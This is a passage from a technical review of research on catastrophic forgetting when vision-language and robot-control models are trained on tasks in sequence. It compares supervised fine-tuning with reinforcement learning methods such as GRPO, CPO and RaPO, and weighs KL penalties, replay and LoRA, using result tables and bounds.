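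Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the link between KL and forgetting holds for the largest models. They also did not test reinforcement learning on outputs from slightly older versions of the model, which is common in large training runs. Nearly all of these comparisons stop after one new task, but a loss of one or two points that hardly matters after one round could add up over many.

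## Five visual reasoning tasks in a row: two studies that disagree

A model that keeps its old skills after learning one task may still lose them over a longer sequence. Two studies tested this on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and drew opposite conclusions. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning preserved almost everything a model had learned from seven tasks. Luo and colleagues found serious forgetting over five newer tasks. Both found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Their results differ less than their conclusions suggest, and different training settings could explain part of the remaining difference.

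### Seven older tasks

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, without replay. They compared SFT with GRPO and two similar algorithms, RLOO and ReMax, which both subtract a baseline from each attempt's reward. RLOO's baseline is the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt, and ReMax's is the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In GRPO, a correct answer earned 90% of the reward and the required format earned the other 10%.

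These are the accuracies at the end of the whole sequence, in per cent:

| Task, in training order | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| VizWiz (blind people's questions about their photographs) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Geometry3K (geometry problems) | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
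| PathVQA (pathology images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Super-CLEVR (computer-generated scenes) | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Average | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

Average forgetting, measured from the best accuracy the model reached on each task, was 10.4 points for SFT, 3.8 for ReMax, 2.3 for GRPO and 2.1 for RLOO. Adding the forgetting back to the final average gives the average best accuracy, which was 64.4% for SFT and 62.3% for GRPO. SFT therefore learned slightly more, but GRPO finished ahead because it forgot less. ReMax also forgot much less than SFT, but it had learned so little that its final average, 53.9%, was no better than SFT's.

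SFT probably scored low in geometry because the model had stopped reasoning before it answered, not because it forgot. A model trained by SFT on all seven tasks together scored only 18.1% there, so the order of the tasks cannot be the cause. GRPO also fell to 23.8% in geometry when the researchers trained the model to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Across all seven tasks, GRPO without reasoning still averaged 59.4%, so written reasoning does not explain GRPO's stability.

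The researchers also tested general abilities they had not trained. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. SFT on all the tasks at once also lowered the MMLU-Pro score, to 33.2%, so most of that drop did not depend on learning the tasks in sequence.

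SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as reinforcement learning did, which weakens the comparison. Joshi and colleagues showed that lowering the rate can remove most of SFT's forgetting when a model trains on a single new task. Lai and colleagues report only one learning rate for each method, so the gap they found between the methods may partly reflect the rates they chose.

### The reward-variance explanation

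To explain the result, Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update g as gᵀFg. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's answers on old tasks are to a small change in each weight or combination of weights. An update is risky if it moves the weights far in sensitive directions. Their theorem relates the average risk of one reinforcement learning update to that of an SFT update on the same prompt:

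risk of RL update = variance of the reward × risk of SFT update + error

If the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Apart from the error term, reinforcement learning would therefore carry at most a quarter of the risk, and the least on prompts where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

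However, the theorem does not fit GRPO. It assumes that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This makes the average squared advantage 1 whenever the rewards differ, which cancels the variance factor. RLOO doesn't divide, so it keeps the factor, yet models trained with it forgot about as much as those trained with GRPO. Luo and colleagues later found the same for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division.

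The theorem also describes a single update, while the total change depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. The error term is small only when the model is already fairly accurate, which it was not on PathVQA at the start.

Shenfeld and colleagues reject the explanation because, in their chemistry test, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. They describe Lai and colleagues' account as being about learning from negative examples, which doesn't quite match the theorem. But the chemistry result also counts against the theorem, because training only on correct answers subtracts no baseline and so lacks the variance factor.

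Lai and colleagues also tried removing every training example on which the model failed in all of several attempts. They expected this to make training more stable, because such examples give no useful signal. Instead, training on the remaining 48.4% of the data lowered the final average from 60.0% to 57.5% and raised forgetting from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

### Five newer tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that older tests can hide forgetting. Lai and colleagues' datasets came out two to seven years before the model, so its original training may have included similar material, which could make the skills easier to keep. Luo and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning). They looked for recent tasks on which the model, before further training, scored low and gave the correct answers a low probability.

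| Task, in training order | What the model must do | Released | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | Recognise symptoms and operations in medical images | June 2025 | 1,400 |
| Navigation | Give the shortest path as a list of directions | October 2025 | 1,500 |
| We-Math2.0 | Solve geometry problems | August 2025 | 5,300 |
| Puzzle | Put jigsaw pieces in place | October 2025 | 6,000 |
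| FinMME | Read financial charts | May 2025 | 8,000 |

They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides GRPO, they tested GSPO, which limits each update based on the change in the probability of the whole answer rather than of each token. Their main version of GRPO had no KL penalty, and they added one in a separate run. They also tested their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO).

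For the 4-billion-parameter model, these are the mean accuracy on each task just after the model learned it, the mean at the end, and the drop between them:

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 10.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

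Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting here, though only about half as much as SFT. Results were similar at the other two sizes. GRPO lost 11.6 points at 2 billion parameters and 9.5 at 8 billion, while SFT lost 22.2 and 20.0. GSPO caused more forgetting than GRPO at all three sizes. The two smaller GSPO models still finished ahead because they had learned more, but the largest finished one point behind.

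More than half of GRPO's drop in the 4-billion-parameter model came from Navigation. Accuracy on that task fell from 46.1% to 11.0% as soon as the model trained on geometry. It ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% the model had scored before the five rounds of training.

The scoring may exaggerate this loss, because a path in Navigation earns no credit unless every step is right. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 82% of ten-step paths. At 90% per step, it completes only 35%. But accuracy also fell on the other three earlier tasks, by an average of 7.8 points with GRPO, 9.3 with GSPO and 15.1 with SFT.

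The SFT results are less reliable as a comparison. Luo and colleagues trained the SFT models on final answers alone, so they answered directly, while the models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first. SFT also failed to teach the last task, FinMME. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% on it before any training and 34.6% straight after training on it. Scores also fell below their starting point at the other two model sizes. A better SFT set-up might have narrowed the gap between the methods, but it wouldn't change the reinforcement learning models' losses on old tasks.

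### How far apart the two results are

The MRCL models had more to lose, because they started lower and gained more. One way to allow for this is to divide the forgetting by the average gain from training:

| Study and method | Average gain | Later lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, SFT | 14.9 | 10.4 | 70% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO with KL penalty | 12.8 | 2.3 | 18% |
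| Luo and colleagues, SFT | 28.0 | 22.5 | 80% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO with KL penalty | 24.2 | 6.5 | 27% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO | 24.9 | 10.9 | 44% |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | 35.6 | 14.1 | 40% |

The comparison is rough, since the first study measured losses from each task's best score and the second from the score just after learning. But the most similar methods, the two versions of GRPO with a KL penalty, lost 18% and 27% of what they had gained. Those figures are proportionally much closer than 2.3 and 10.9 points.

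The remaining difference could come from the newer tasks, as Luo and colleagues believe. But they also used a learning rate for reinforcement learning five times as high as Lai and colleagues did, and the two studies used different models. Neither study trained the same model on both sets of tasks with the same settings, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of familiarity.

A third study used the lower learning rate and a KL penalty and still found forgetting. In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on eight tasks. The first five covered different subjects (satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance). The last three required different abilities (reading text in images, mathematics and logic, and operating a computer interface). GRPO's average forgetting stayed below 1 point through the first five tasks, then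 rose to 1.7 after text reading and 5.8 after mathematics. It ended at 6.0, compared with 10.5 for SFT.

This pattern suggests that forgetting depends on how different the tasks are as well as how many there are, so a sequence of similar tasks can make a method look more stable than it would be on more varied ones. For instance, *Simple Recipe Works* reports less than 2% forgetting when robot-control models learned a series of tasks with LoRA.

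Liu and colleagues' results also show that forgetting alone does not determine final accuracy. SFT forgot more than GRPO but finished with a higher average accuracy, 60.1% against 54.7%, because it had learned the tasks better. Its forgetting reached 39.4 points after training on mathematics, then fell to 10.5 after training on computer interfaces. Much of the lost accuracy returned without retraining on the earlier tasks, so those skills had not been erased. The mathematics training may have lowered the scores by changing how the model presented its answers.

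### Why drift on old prompts limits forgetting

Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to drift on old tasks. The bound given earlier, B × √(H/2 × prior-task KL), can be derived in four steps.

1. For one old prompt, take the total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences) between the old and new policies' probabilities for every possible answer. If the reward has range B, the expected reward can change by at most B times this distance.
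2. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two distributions over whole answers.
3. Averaging over prompts keeps the inequality, because the mean of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of their mean.
4. The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token. For answers of up to H tokens, that is H times the average per-token divergence, measured on text generated by the old policy.

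With a reward range of 1, answers of 100 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0002, the bound is √(50 × 0.0002) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. It rises to 32 points for answers of 1,000 tokens and 45 points for answers of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in these experiments.

Besides being loose for long answers, the bound guarantees that forgetting is small only when the divergence is small. A large divergence doesn't imply much forgetting, since a model can reword its reasoning completely and still reach the right answer. This may be why Rojas Nunez and colleagues could find better retention in a model whose outputs on old tasks had diverged further.

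GRPO's penalty uses different prompts from the divergence in the bound and runs in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old. Measuring KL on prior tasks directly would require old prompts and fresh text from the old policy, which a developer may not have or may not want to pay for. Shenfeld and colleagues make a related point about general-purpose models, which have too many earlier tasks to list. CPO is meant to limit drift on old tasks without using their data.

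### Continual Policy Optimization

CPO starts from an approximation. Just after the model has learned a task, the divergence from its own old policy is zero, which is the lowest possible value, so its slope with respect to every weight is also zero. For small changes, what remains is a curved term:

prior-task KL ≈ ½ × Σ Fₖ × (change in weight k)²

Fₖ is weight k's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and the approximation ignores interactions between weights. Elastic weight consolidation, the spring-like method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, uses the same form. Calculating the Fₖ values takes an extra pass over old-task data, which is a drawback for a large model.

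CPO uses less compute by replacing that calculation with a guess that the weights which moved furthest while the model learned a task matter most to that task. Luo and colleagues prove that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to Fₖ times a coefficient that differs between weights. If the coefficients are similar enough, ranking the weights by movement gives roughly the same order as ranking by Fₖ.

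But the proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which a weight's step is proportional to its gradient. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This weakens the link between how far a weight moves and how important it is, so the support for the guess comes mainly from the experiments.

The full method has three steps:

1. Train on the first task with GSPO, without any added penalty.
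2. After each task, find the weights that moved most in each weight matrix and add them to a protected set. For the two larger models this was the top 2.5%, and for the smallest the top 10%.
3. During the next task, add a penalty to the training objective equal to 100 times the average absolute change in the protected weights since the last checkpoint.

This is an L1 penalty, because it uses the absolute change. An L2 penalty uses the square, so it pulls less on smaller changes and lets many weights drift slightly. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on small and large changes, so it keeps most protected weights almost exactly where they were. Since each new task resets the reference to the latest checkpoint, small movements could still add up over a long sequence.

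Luo and colleagues tested these choices on the 4-billion-parameter model. All the versions learned new tasks about equally well, with averages between 69.2% and 70.1% just after learning, but their final averages differed:

| Method | Final average |
|---|---|
| GSPO | 55.9 |
| L1 penalty on randomly chosen weights | 56.2 |
| L2 penalty on the weights that moved most | 57.4 |
| L1 penalty on the weights that moved most (CPO) | 67.3 |

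Most of the gain therefore depended on both the choice of weights and the L1 penalty. The random control shows that restraining the same number of weights, without selecting which ones, does little. The L2 result is weaker evidence because the researchers report only one strength for that penalty.

CPO also worked on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the drop was only 1.8 points. It worked much less well on the smallest model, where the drop was 11.5 points, about the same as GRPO's, and Navigation ended at 23.7%, compared with 73.7% and 79.6% in the larger models. CPO still had the best final average at that size, 53.8%, compared with 49.9% for GSPO. Luo and colleagues did not compare CPO with replay or with elastic weight consolidation under reinforcement learning, so how much CPO improves on older methods is unclear.

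They also tested the models on 11 outside benchmarks, covering mathematics, documents, counting and other skills. This table gives the average scores:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50.1 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| 4 billion | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |
| 8 billion | 59.7 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 65.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning damaged general skills at every model size, unlike GRPO in Lai and colleagues' tests. CPO preserved the average general-skills score in the smallest model and raised it in the other two. Luo and colleagues suggest that useful skills from each task could build up because later training no longer destroyed them. But scores on some tests fell sharply. In the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO raised the score on MathVista, a mathematics test, from 56.9% to 73.9% but lowered the score on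 RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, from 68.2% to 49.4%. SFT scored slightly higher on RealWorldQA, at 51.2%.

### Equally good answers can drift by different amounts

CPO constrains the weights, but a developer can also change which answers earn a reward during training. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to recognise 200 kinds of object in ten stages of 20, using five labelled images of each kind. Forgetting was 20.0 points with GRPO and 39.8 with SFT.

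They then looked at prompts on which every GRPO attempt had earned full reward, and measured how far each attempt had drifted from the policy saved after the previous stage. Attempts with the same reward differed greatly in drift, and the differences grew during training.

To test whether this mattered, they changed the rewards on such prompts in the later stages. Giving no reward to correct attempts with above-average drift reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those attempts increased it.

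This is good evidence that a push towards low-drift answers protects old skills, but weaker evidence about why training with GRPO causes forgetting. When every attempt at a prompt succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the prompt provides no reward signal. When some attempts succeed and others fail, GRPO gives all the right ones the same advantage, regardless of drift. That could still do harm, but the researchers did not alter the rewards on those mixed prompts.

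Their method, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), turns the push into a smooth bonus. For each attempt, it averages over the tokens the log-probability under the current policy minus the log-probability under the previous stage's policy, and counts a negative result as zero. The total reward is then

task reward + 0.5 × exp(−20 × drift)

Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.05 would get bonuses of 0.41 and 0.18, so the model learns to prefer the first. RaPO also replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with a running average that carries over from one stage to the next, so the size of the updates doesn't jump when a new stage begins.

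| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.7 | 20.0 |
| GRPO with the running average | 79.4 | 13.2 |
| GRPO with the drift bonus | 82.6 | 8.4 |
| RaPO (both) | 85.9 | 4.7 |

These results are averages over three random orders of the classes. GRPO training on all 200 classes at once reached 91.5%, so RaPO closed most of the gap.

Part of the measured forgetting comes from the test becoming harder. The prompt lists every class the model has seen so far, so the model chooses from 20 names after the first stage and from 200 at the end. When Lou and colleagues kept the list of classes fixed and changed only the style of the images, forgetting under GRPO was 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.6 on another.

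RaPO measures drift only on new-task prompts, yet it greatly reduces forgetting. In every stage the model has to name the object in an image, so this result fits Luo and colleagues' view that new-task KL is informative when old and new prompts are similar. Lou and colleagues did not test the harder question of whether RaPO's bonus would protect Navigation while a model learns geometry.

### Whether a KL penalty prevents forgetting

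Three of these studies trained GRPO both with and without a KL penalty on the new task. The figures for Lou and colleagues' object detection test are scores for finding and labelling objects, and the other scores are accuracies:

| Test | Final score without / with penalty | Forgetting without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 59.5 / 60.0 | not reported / 2.3 |
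| Luo and colleagues, 4 billion | 48.5 / 52.2 | 10.9 / 6.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, 2 billion | 44.3 / 42.3 | 11.6 / 6.5 |
| Lou and colleagues, image classes | 73.6 / 74.7 | 22.9 / 20.0 |
| Lou and colleagues, object detection | 13.1 / 14.6 | 8.2 / 6.7 |

The penalty reduced forgetting by over 4 points at both model sizes for which Luo and colleagues report results, which contradicts their conclusion that it fails to reduce forgetting and only makes the model learn less. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered average accuracy just after learning by only 0.7 points and raised the final average by 3.7. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered these averages by 7.1 and 2.0 points. They did not report a run with the penalty at 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the reduction in forgetting would outweigh the loss in learning in a larger model.

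At 2 billion parameters, the penalty reduced forgetting partly because the model learned navigation less well in the first place, reaching only 25.9%, compared with 54.8% without the penalty. But the average loss on the other three earlier tasks also fell, from 6.8 points to 3.7.

In Lai and colleagues' test, the final averages with and without the penalty were almost equal, but training without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The model trained without the penalty also did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2%, against 88.5% for the model trained with the penalty.

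Luo and colleagues also misread *RL's Razor* on KL regularisation. They write that it credits part of reinforcement learning's stability to this regularisation, but its experiments used no KL penalty. *RL's Razor* does recommend that future algorithms explicitly minimise KL divergence. A penalty that limits learning too much is a problem for that recommendation, but it does not refute the paper's finding that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting.

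The evidence therefore suggests that a KL penalty usually reduces forgetting somewhat but does not prevent it. Liu and colleagues used one throughout, and GRPO still lost 6 points. How much the penalty helps probably depends on its strength and on the reference model. It was four times as strong in Luo and colleagues' runs as in the other two studies that give a figure. Lou and colleagues varied the reference model only for their drift bonus, not for the KL penalty. Forgetting was 4.7 points when the reference was the policy from the previous stage, 7.2 when it was the policy from the first stage, and 9.4 when it was the original model, which had none of the newly learned skills to protect.

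## Robot-control models trained on one task after another

A penalty that keeps a model close to its old weights can slow new learning, so it is worth using only if plain training would cause serious forgetting. In simulated robotics, plain training sometimes causes almost no forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works*, by Hu, Shim and colleagues, trained robot-control models on one task after another with GRPO and LoRA. With plain training, success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 points, and every method tested for preventing forgetting gave a lower final score.

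### The models and the tasks

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a language model that can already process images and train it to imitate recorded robot movements.

Hu and colleagues used three robot-control models. OpenVLA builds on the language model Llama 2 and writes each movement as a series of tokens, so GRPO works much as it does on text. OpenVLA-OFT is a variant that outputs several movements at a time. Pi-0 turns random noise into a smooth movement through a fixed calculation, so they had to add randomness to that calculation before GRPO could compare different attempts.

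The models trained on five simulated benchmarks. Three came from LIBERO, a collection of table-top tasks. The other two were RoboCasa, which is set in kitchens, and ManiSkill. Each benchmark had four or five training tasks and the same number of held-out tasks, which the model never practised. Each model first trained on some demonstrations so that it would sometimes succeed. On libero-spatial, the model succeeded 56.9% of the time after training on ten demonstrations.

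OpenVLA-OFT then made 10,240 attempts at each libero-spatial task during reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. It could not return to a task after training on it. The LoRA adapter had about 100 million trainable parameters, compared with 7 billion parameters in the model. Every experiment used three random seeds, and the study took about 3,600 GPU-days.

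They compared this plain sequential training with six methods meant to protect old skills:

- Elastic weight consolidation is the spring-like penalty on changes to important weights.
- Expert replay stores expert demonstrations and keeps training the model to imitate them.
- Dark experience replay stores the model's past attempts and trains it to go on giving the same output scores on them.
- Dynamic weight expansion trains a separate LoRA adapter for each task.
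- SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the pretrained layers than for the layers that output actions.
- RETAIN keeps only half of the weight change from each task.

Joint training on all the tasks at once served as the upper limit.

### Protection that cost plasticity

These are the results on libero-spatial, with forward transfer measured just before the model trains on each task.

| Method | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Forward transfer (points) | Change on held-out tasks (points) |
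|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 81.2 | 0.3 | +3.9 | +5.6 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 | 0.6 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Dynamic weight expansion | 79.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | +0.7 | +3.7 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +4.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.1 | 0.7 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | – | – | −0.3 |

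Elastic weight consolidation finished 15 points behind sequential training because the model learned less. Adding the measured forgetting back to the final scores gives an average success rate just after learning each task of about 67% with elastic weight consolidation and 81% with sequential training. Dynamic weight expansion gives each task its own adapter, so the model cannot forget earlier tasks, but nothing it learns on one task helps with another.

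Hu and colleagues tried settings for the protective methods within a factor of ten of the published values. A weak enough penalty would make elastic weight consolidation identical to plain training, so its low score shows that there was little forgetting to prevent here, not that the method always does harm.

Sequential training also came closest to joint training on the other two LIBERO benchmarks. On libero-object, it reached 93.2%, compared with 95.7% for joint training, with 1.0 points of forgetting. On libero-long-horizon, it reached 89.8%, compared with 90.5%, and success on earlier tasks rose by 2.4 points. Some protective methods did better on individual measures. On libero-object, for example, expert replay improved performance on held-out tasks by 7.1 points, compared with 5.8 for sequential training.

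The model forgot little even though it had learned a lot. It gained about 24 points on libero-spatial and 38 on libero-object, and later lost about 1% and 3% of those gains. By comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues trained with GRPO on MRCL lost 44% of its gain.

The result also held when Hu and colleagues gave each task a different camera angle, lighting level or robot position, and when they changed the order of the tasks. Forgetting never exceeded 1.6 points. It was also close to zero for Pi-0 on RoboCasa and OpenVLA on ManiSkill, though Pi-0 only improved from 18.9% to 29.5%. In three settings where joint training was about 5 points ahead, doubling the practice on the weakest task closed the gap. In a longer test, the model learned 30 LIBERO tasks in a row and retained its earlier skills well.

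### Removing one part at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the stability to the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning. They tested this on libero-spatial by replacing each of them in turn. In this table, the success just after learning follows from the final success and the forgetting:

| Version | Before training | Just after learning | At the end | Forgetting |
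|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 81 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| SFT instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 93 | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9 | 40 | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Small network instead of the pretrained model | 66.8 | 22 | 13.1 | 11.4 |

Success on held-out tasks fell by more than 50 points in all three altered versions, to about 1% or less.

The SFT version clearly suffered catastrophic forgetting, since it learned each task very well and then lost most of what it had learned. The other two versions, by contrast, were on average less successful at a task just after training on it than before the sequence began. This happened because training on the first tasks had already damaged the skills needed for later ones, and GRPO learns little when nearly every attempt fails.

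These two tests are therefore weaker evidence about forgetting. The version without LoRA used the same learning rate as the original, 0.00002, and the researchers report no run at a lower one. Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can account for most of the forgetting in SFT, and the same could be true here. The small network had 12 million parameters, a different architecture and far less pretraining, so the test cannot show which difference mattered.

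### The proposed mechanism

Hu and colleagues adopt the explanation for on-policy learning from *RL's Razor*, that training on the model's own attempts keeps it close to its starting policy. They offer their own explanations for the other two parts.

Their argument about large models is geometric. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of 1/√d. That is about 0.0003 for 12 million weights and 0.00001 for 7 billion. An update for a new task is then unlikely to point in a direction that matters to old ones. To check this, they calculated a "Fisher energy" for each model:

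Fisher energy = Σ fₖgₖ² / Σ gₖ²

Here gₖ is the new task's gradient for weight k, and fₖ is how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight, scaled so that the highest sensitivity is 1. Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01. If the gradient is 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second, the energy is 0.02. If the gradients are swapped, the energy is 0.99, and the update is much more likely to damage the old behaviour. The large model's energy was 0.02 and the small network's was 0.16.

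The comparison is suggestive, but each model's scale depends on its own most sensitive weight, so one extreme weight in the large model could lower its score. Size alone also doesn't prevent collapse, since the same large model collapsed when all its weights were trainable.

To study LoRA, the researchers measured the effective rank and nuclear norm of the weight changes. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer changed, and the nuclear norm measures the total size of the change.

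| Training | Effective rank, mean | Effective rank, spread between layers | Nuclear norm | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

LoRA at rank 512 changed the layers in nearly as many directions as full training did, yet caused hardly any forgetting, so a low rank is not what protects the model. Hu and colleagues point instead to how unevenly full training changed the layers, which may have overwritten a few of them almost completely. But full training also changed the weights about ten times as much in total, so a simpler explanation is that it moved them too far at this learning rate. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

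They argue that LoRA doesn't limit learning here because reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. The five libero-spatial tasks supply about 51,000 bits in total, which an adapter with 100 million numbers can easily absorb. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies every movement, which could explain why LoRA sometimes falls behind full training in SFT.

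### Why other studies find more forgetting

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, argue that results like these overstate how stable robot models are. They object that simulated tasks are too alike and that pretraining may already have covered them. They also say that Hu and colleagues set the numerical scale for robot movements using data from the whole sequence of tasks, including those the model had not yet reached.

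Zhu and colleagues trained Pi-0.5, a newer relative of Pi-0, on five tasks with a real robot arm, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel. It lost an average of 81.0 points on the earlier tasks. On five tasks for two arms, it lost 68.6. But the researchers used SFT and trained all the weights, so they did not test reinforcement learning with LoRA. SFT caused almost as much forgetting in simulation, 78.7 points on libero-spatial, so the simulator doesn't explain why reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting there.

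Reinforcement learning may be this stable only when the tasks are similar. Every libero-spatial task is to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes, whereas MRCL goes from medical images to navigation to geometry. *Taming the Implicit* also suggests that similarity matters, since GRPO's forgetting there rose once the tasks required different abilities. Similarity alone does not prevent forgetting, because SFT still caused it on libero-spatial. Nobody has run the robot experiment with tasks as varied as MRCL's.

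The robot tasks also share one action space of seven numbers, which control the gripper's position, angle and opening, while MRCL's answers include multiple-choice letters, numbers and lists of directions. Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that changing the kind of action is harmful. When they alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, an amount of replay that had been enough for either kind alone no longer protected the two-arm skills. They believe that training on one arm suppresses the outputs for the idle arm. This evidence comes from SFT, so applying it to reinforcement learning is conjecture.

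Hu and colleagues directly tested only one of these possible causes, LoRA, and only at one learning rate. LoRA does not always protect old skills. In an SFT experiment described below, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full training.

The choice of tasks could matter too. Hu and colleagues left out tasks on which the model almost always failed or almost always succeeded, whereas Luo and colleagues looked for tasks on which it scored low. Refining a movement that already works more than half the time probably requires a smaller change than learning an unfamiliar skill, but neither study tested this by varying the starting success rate.

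### Replay in supervised training

Replay could do little for Hu and colleagues because there was almost no forgetting to prevent. In SFT it makes a large difference. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained Pi-0 and another large robot model, GR00T N1.5, to imitate ten LIBERO tasks in a row. For replay, they kept about 20% of each task's data. This table shows forgetting in percentage points:

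| Model and tasks | No protection | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Pi-0, LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped where forgetting was severe, and in the reinforcement learning study it reduced learning where forgetting was negligible. These results are weak evidence that it protects these models from forgetting, although CPO, which also limits changes to selected weights, worked well in the larger models on MRCL.

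Pretraining made replay more efficient. When Liu, Kim and colleagues kept only 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points to forgetting, while smaller models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all of them forgot heavily, but some of the lost skill was still recoverable. When retrained on a forgotten task, Pi-0 regained its best score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%.

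In experiments on real robots, Zhu and colleagues drew one training batch in five from a small store of old demonstrations. This replay raised final scores from 31.4 to 97.2 on the one-arm tasks and from 38.3 to 97.2 on the two-arm tasks. Joint training with the same number of steps scored only 82.6 and 83.2, but most of the one-arm gap came from a single task, pressing a button, and the researchers used only one random seed. With one replay batch in twenty, the model lost 21.1 points to forgetting, and with one in two, it learned new tasks less well.

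### Self-generated replay and spare capacity

A developer may not have the old data, but a language model can write text that resembles it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, save a frozen copy of the model before new training and let it generate text from nothing more than a start marker. They then train the model to minimise

new-task loss + λ × KL(old model‖new model), measured on the generated text

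This penalises something close to prior-task KL, with the model supplying its own substitute for the old prompts.

In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one after another. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it replayed examples it had generated itself. In a second experiment, Marek and colleagues took a model with 205 million parameters, trained on general web text, and trained it further on mathematics. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting of the methods they tried, and self-generated text worked about as well as the real data. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training in this experiment.

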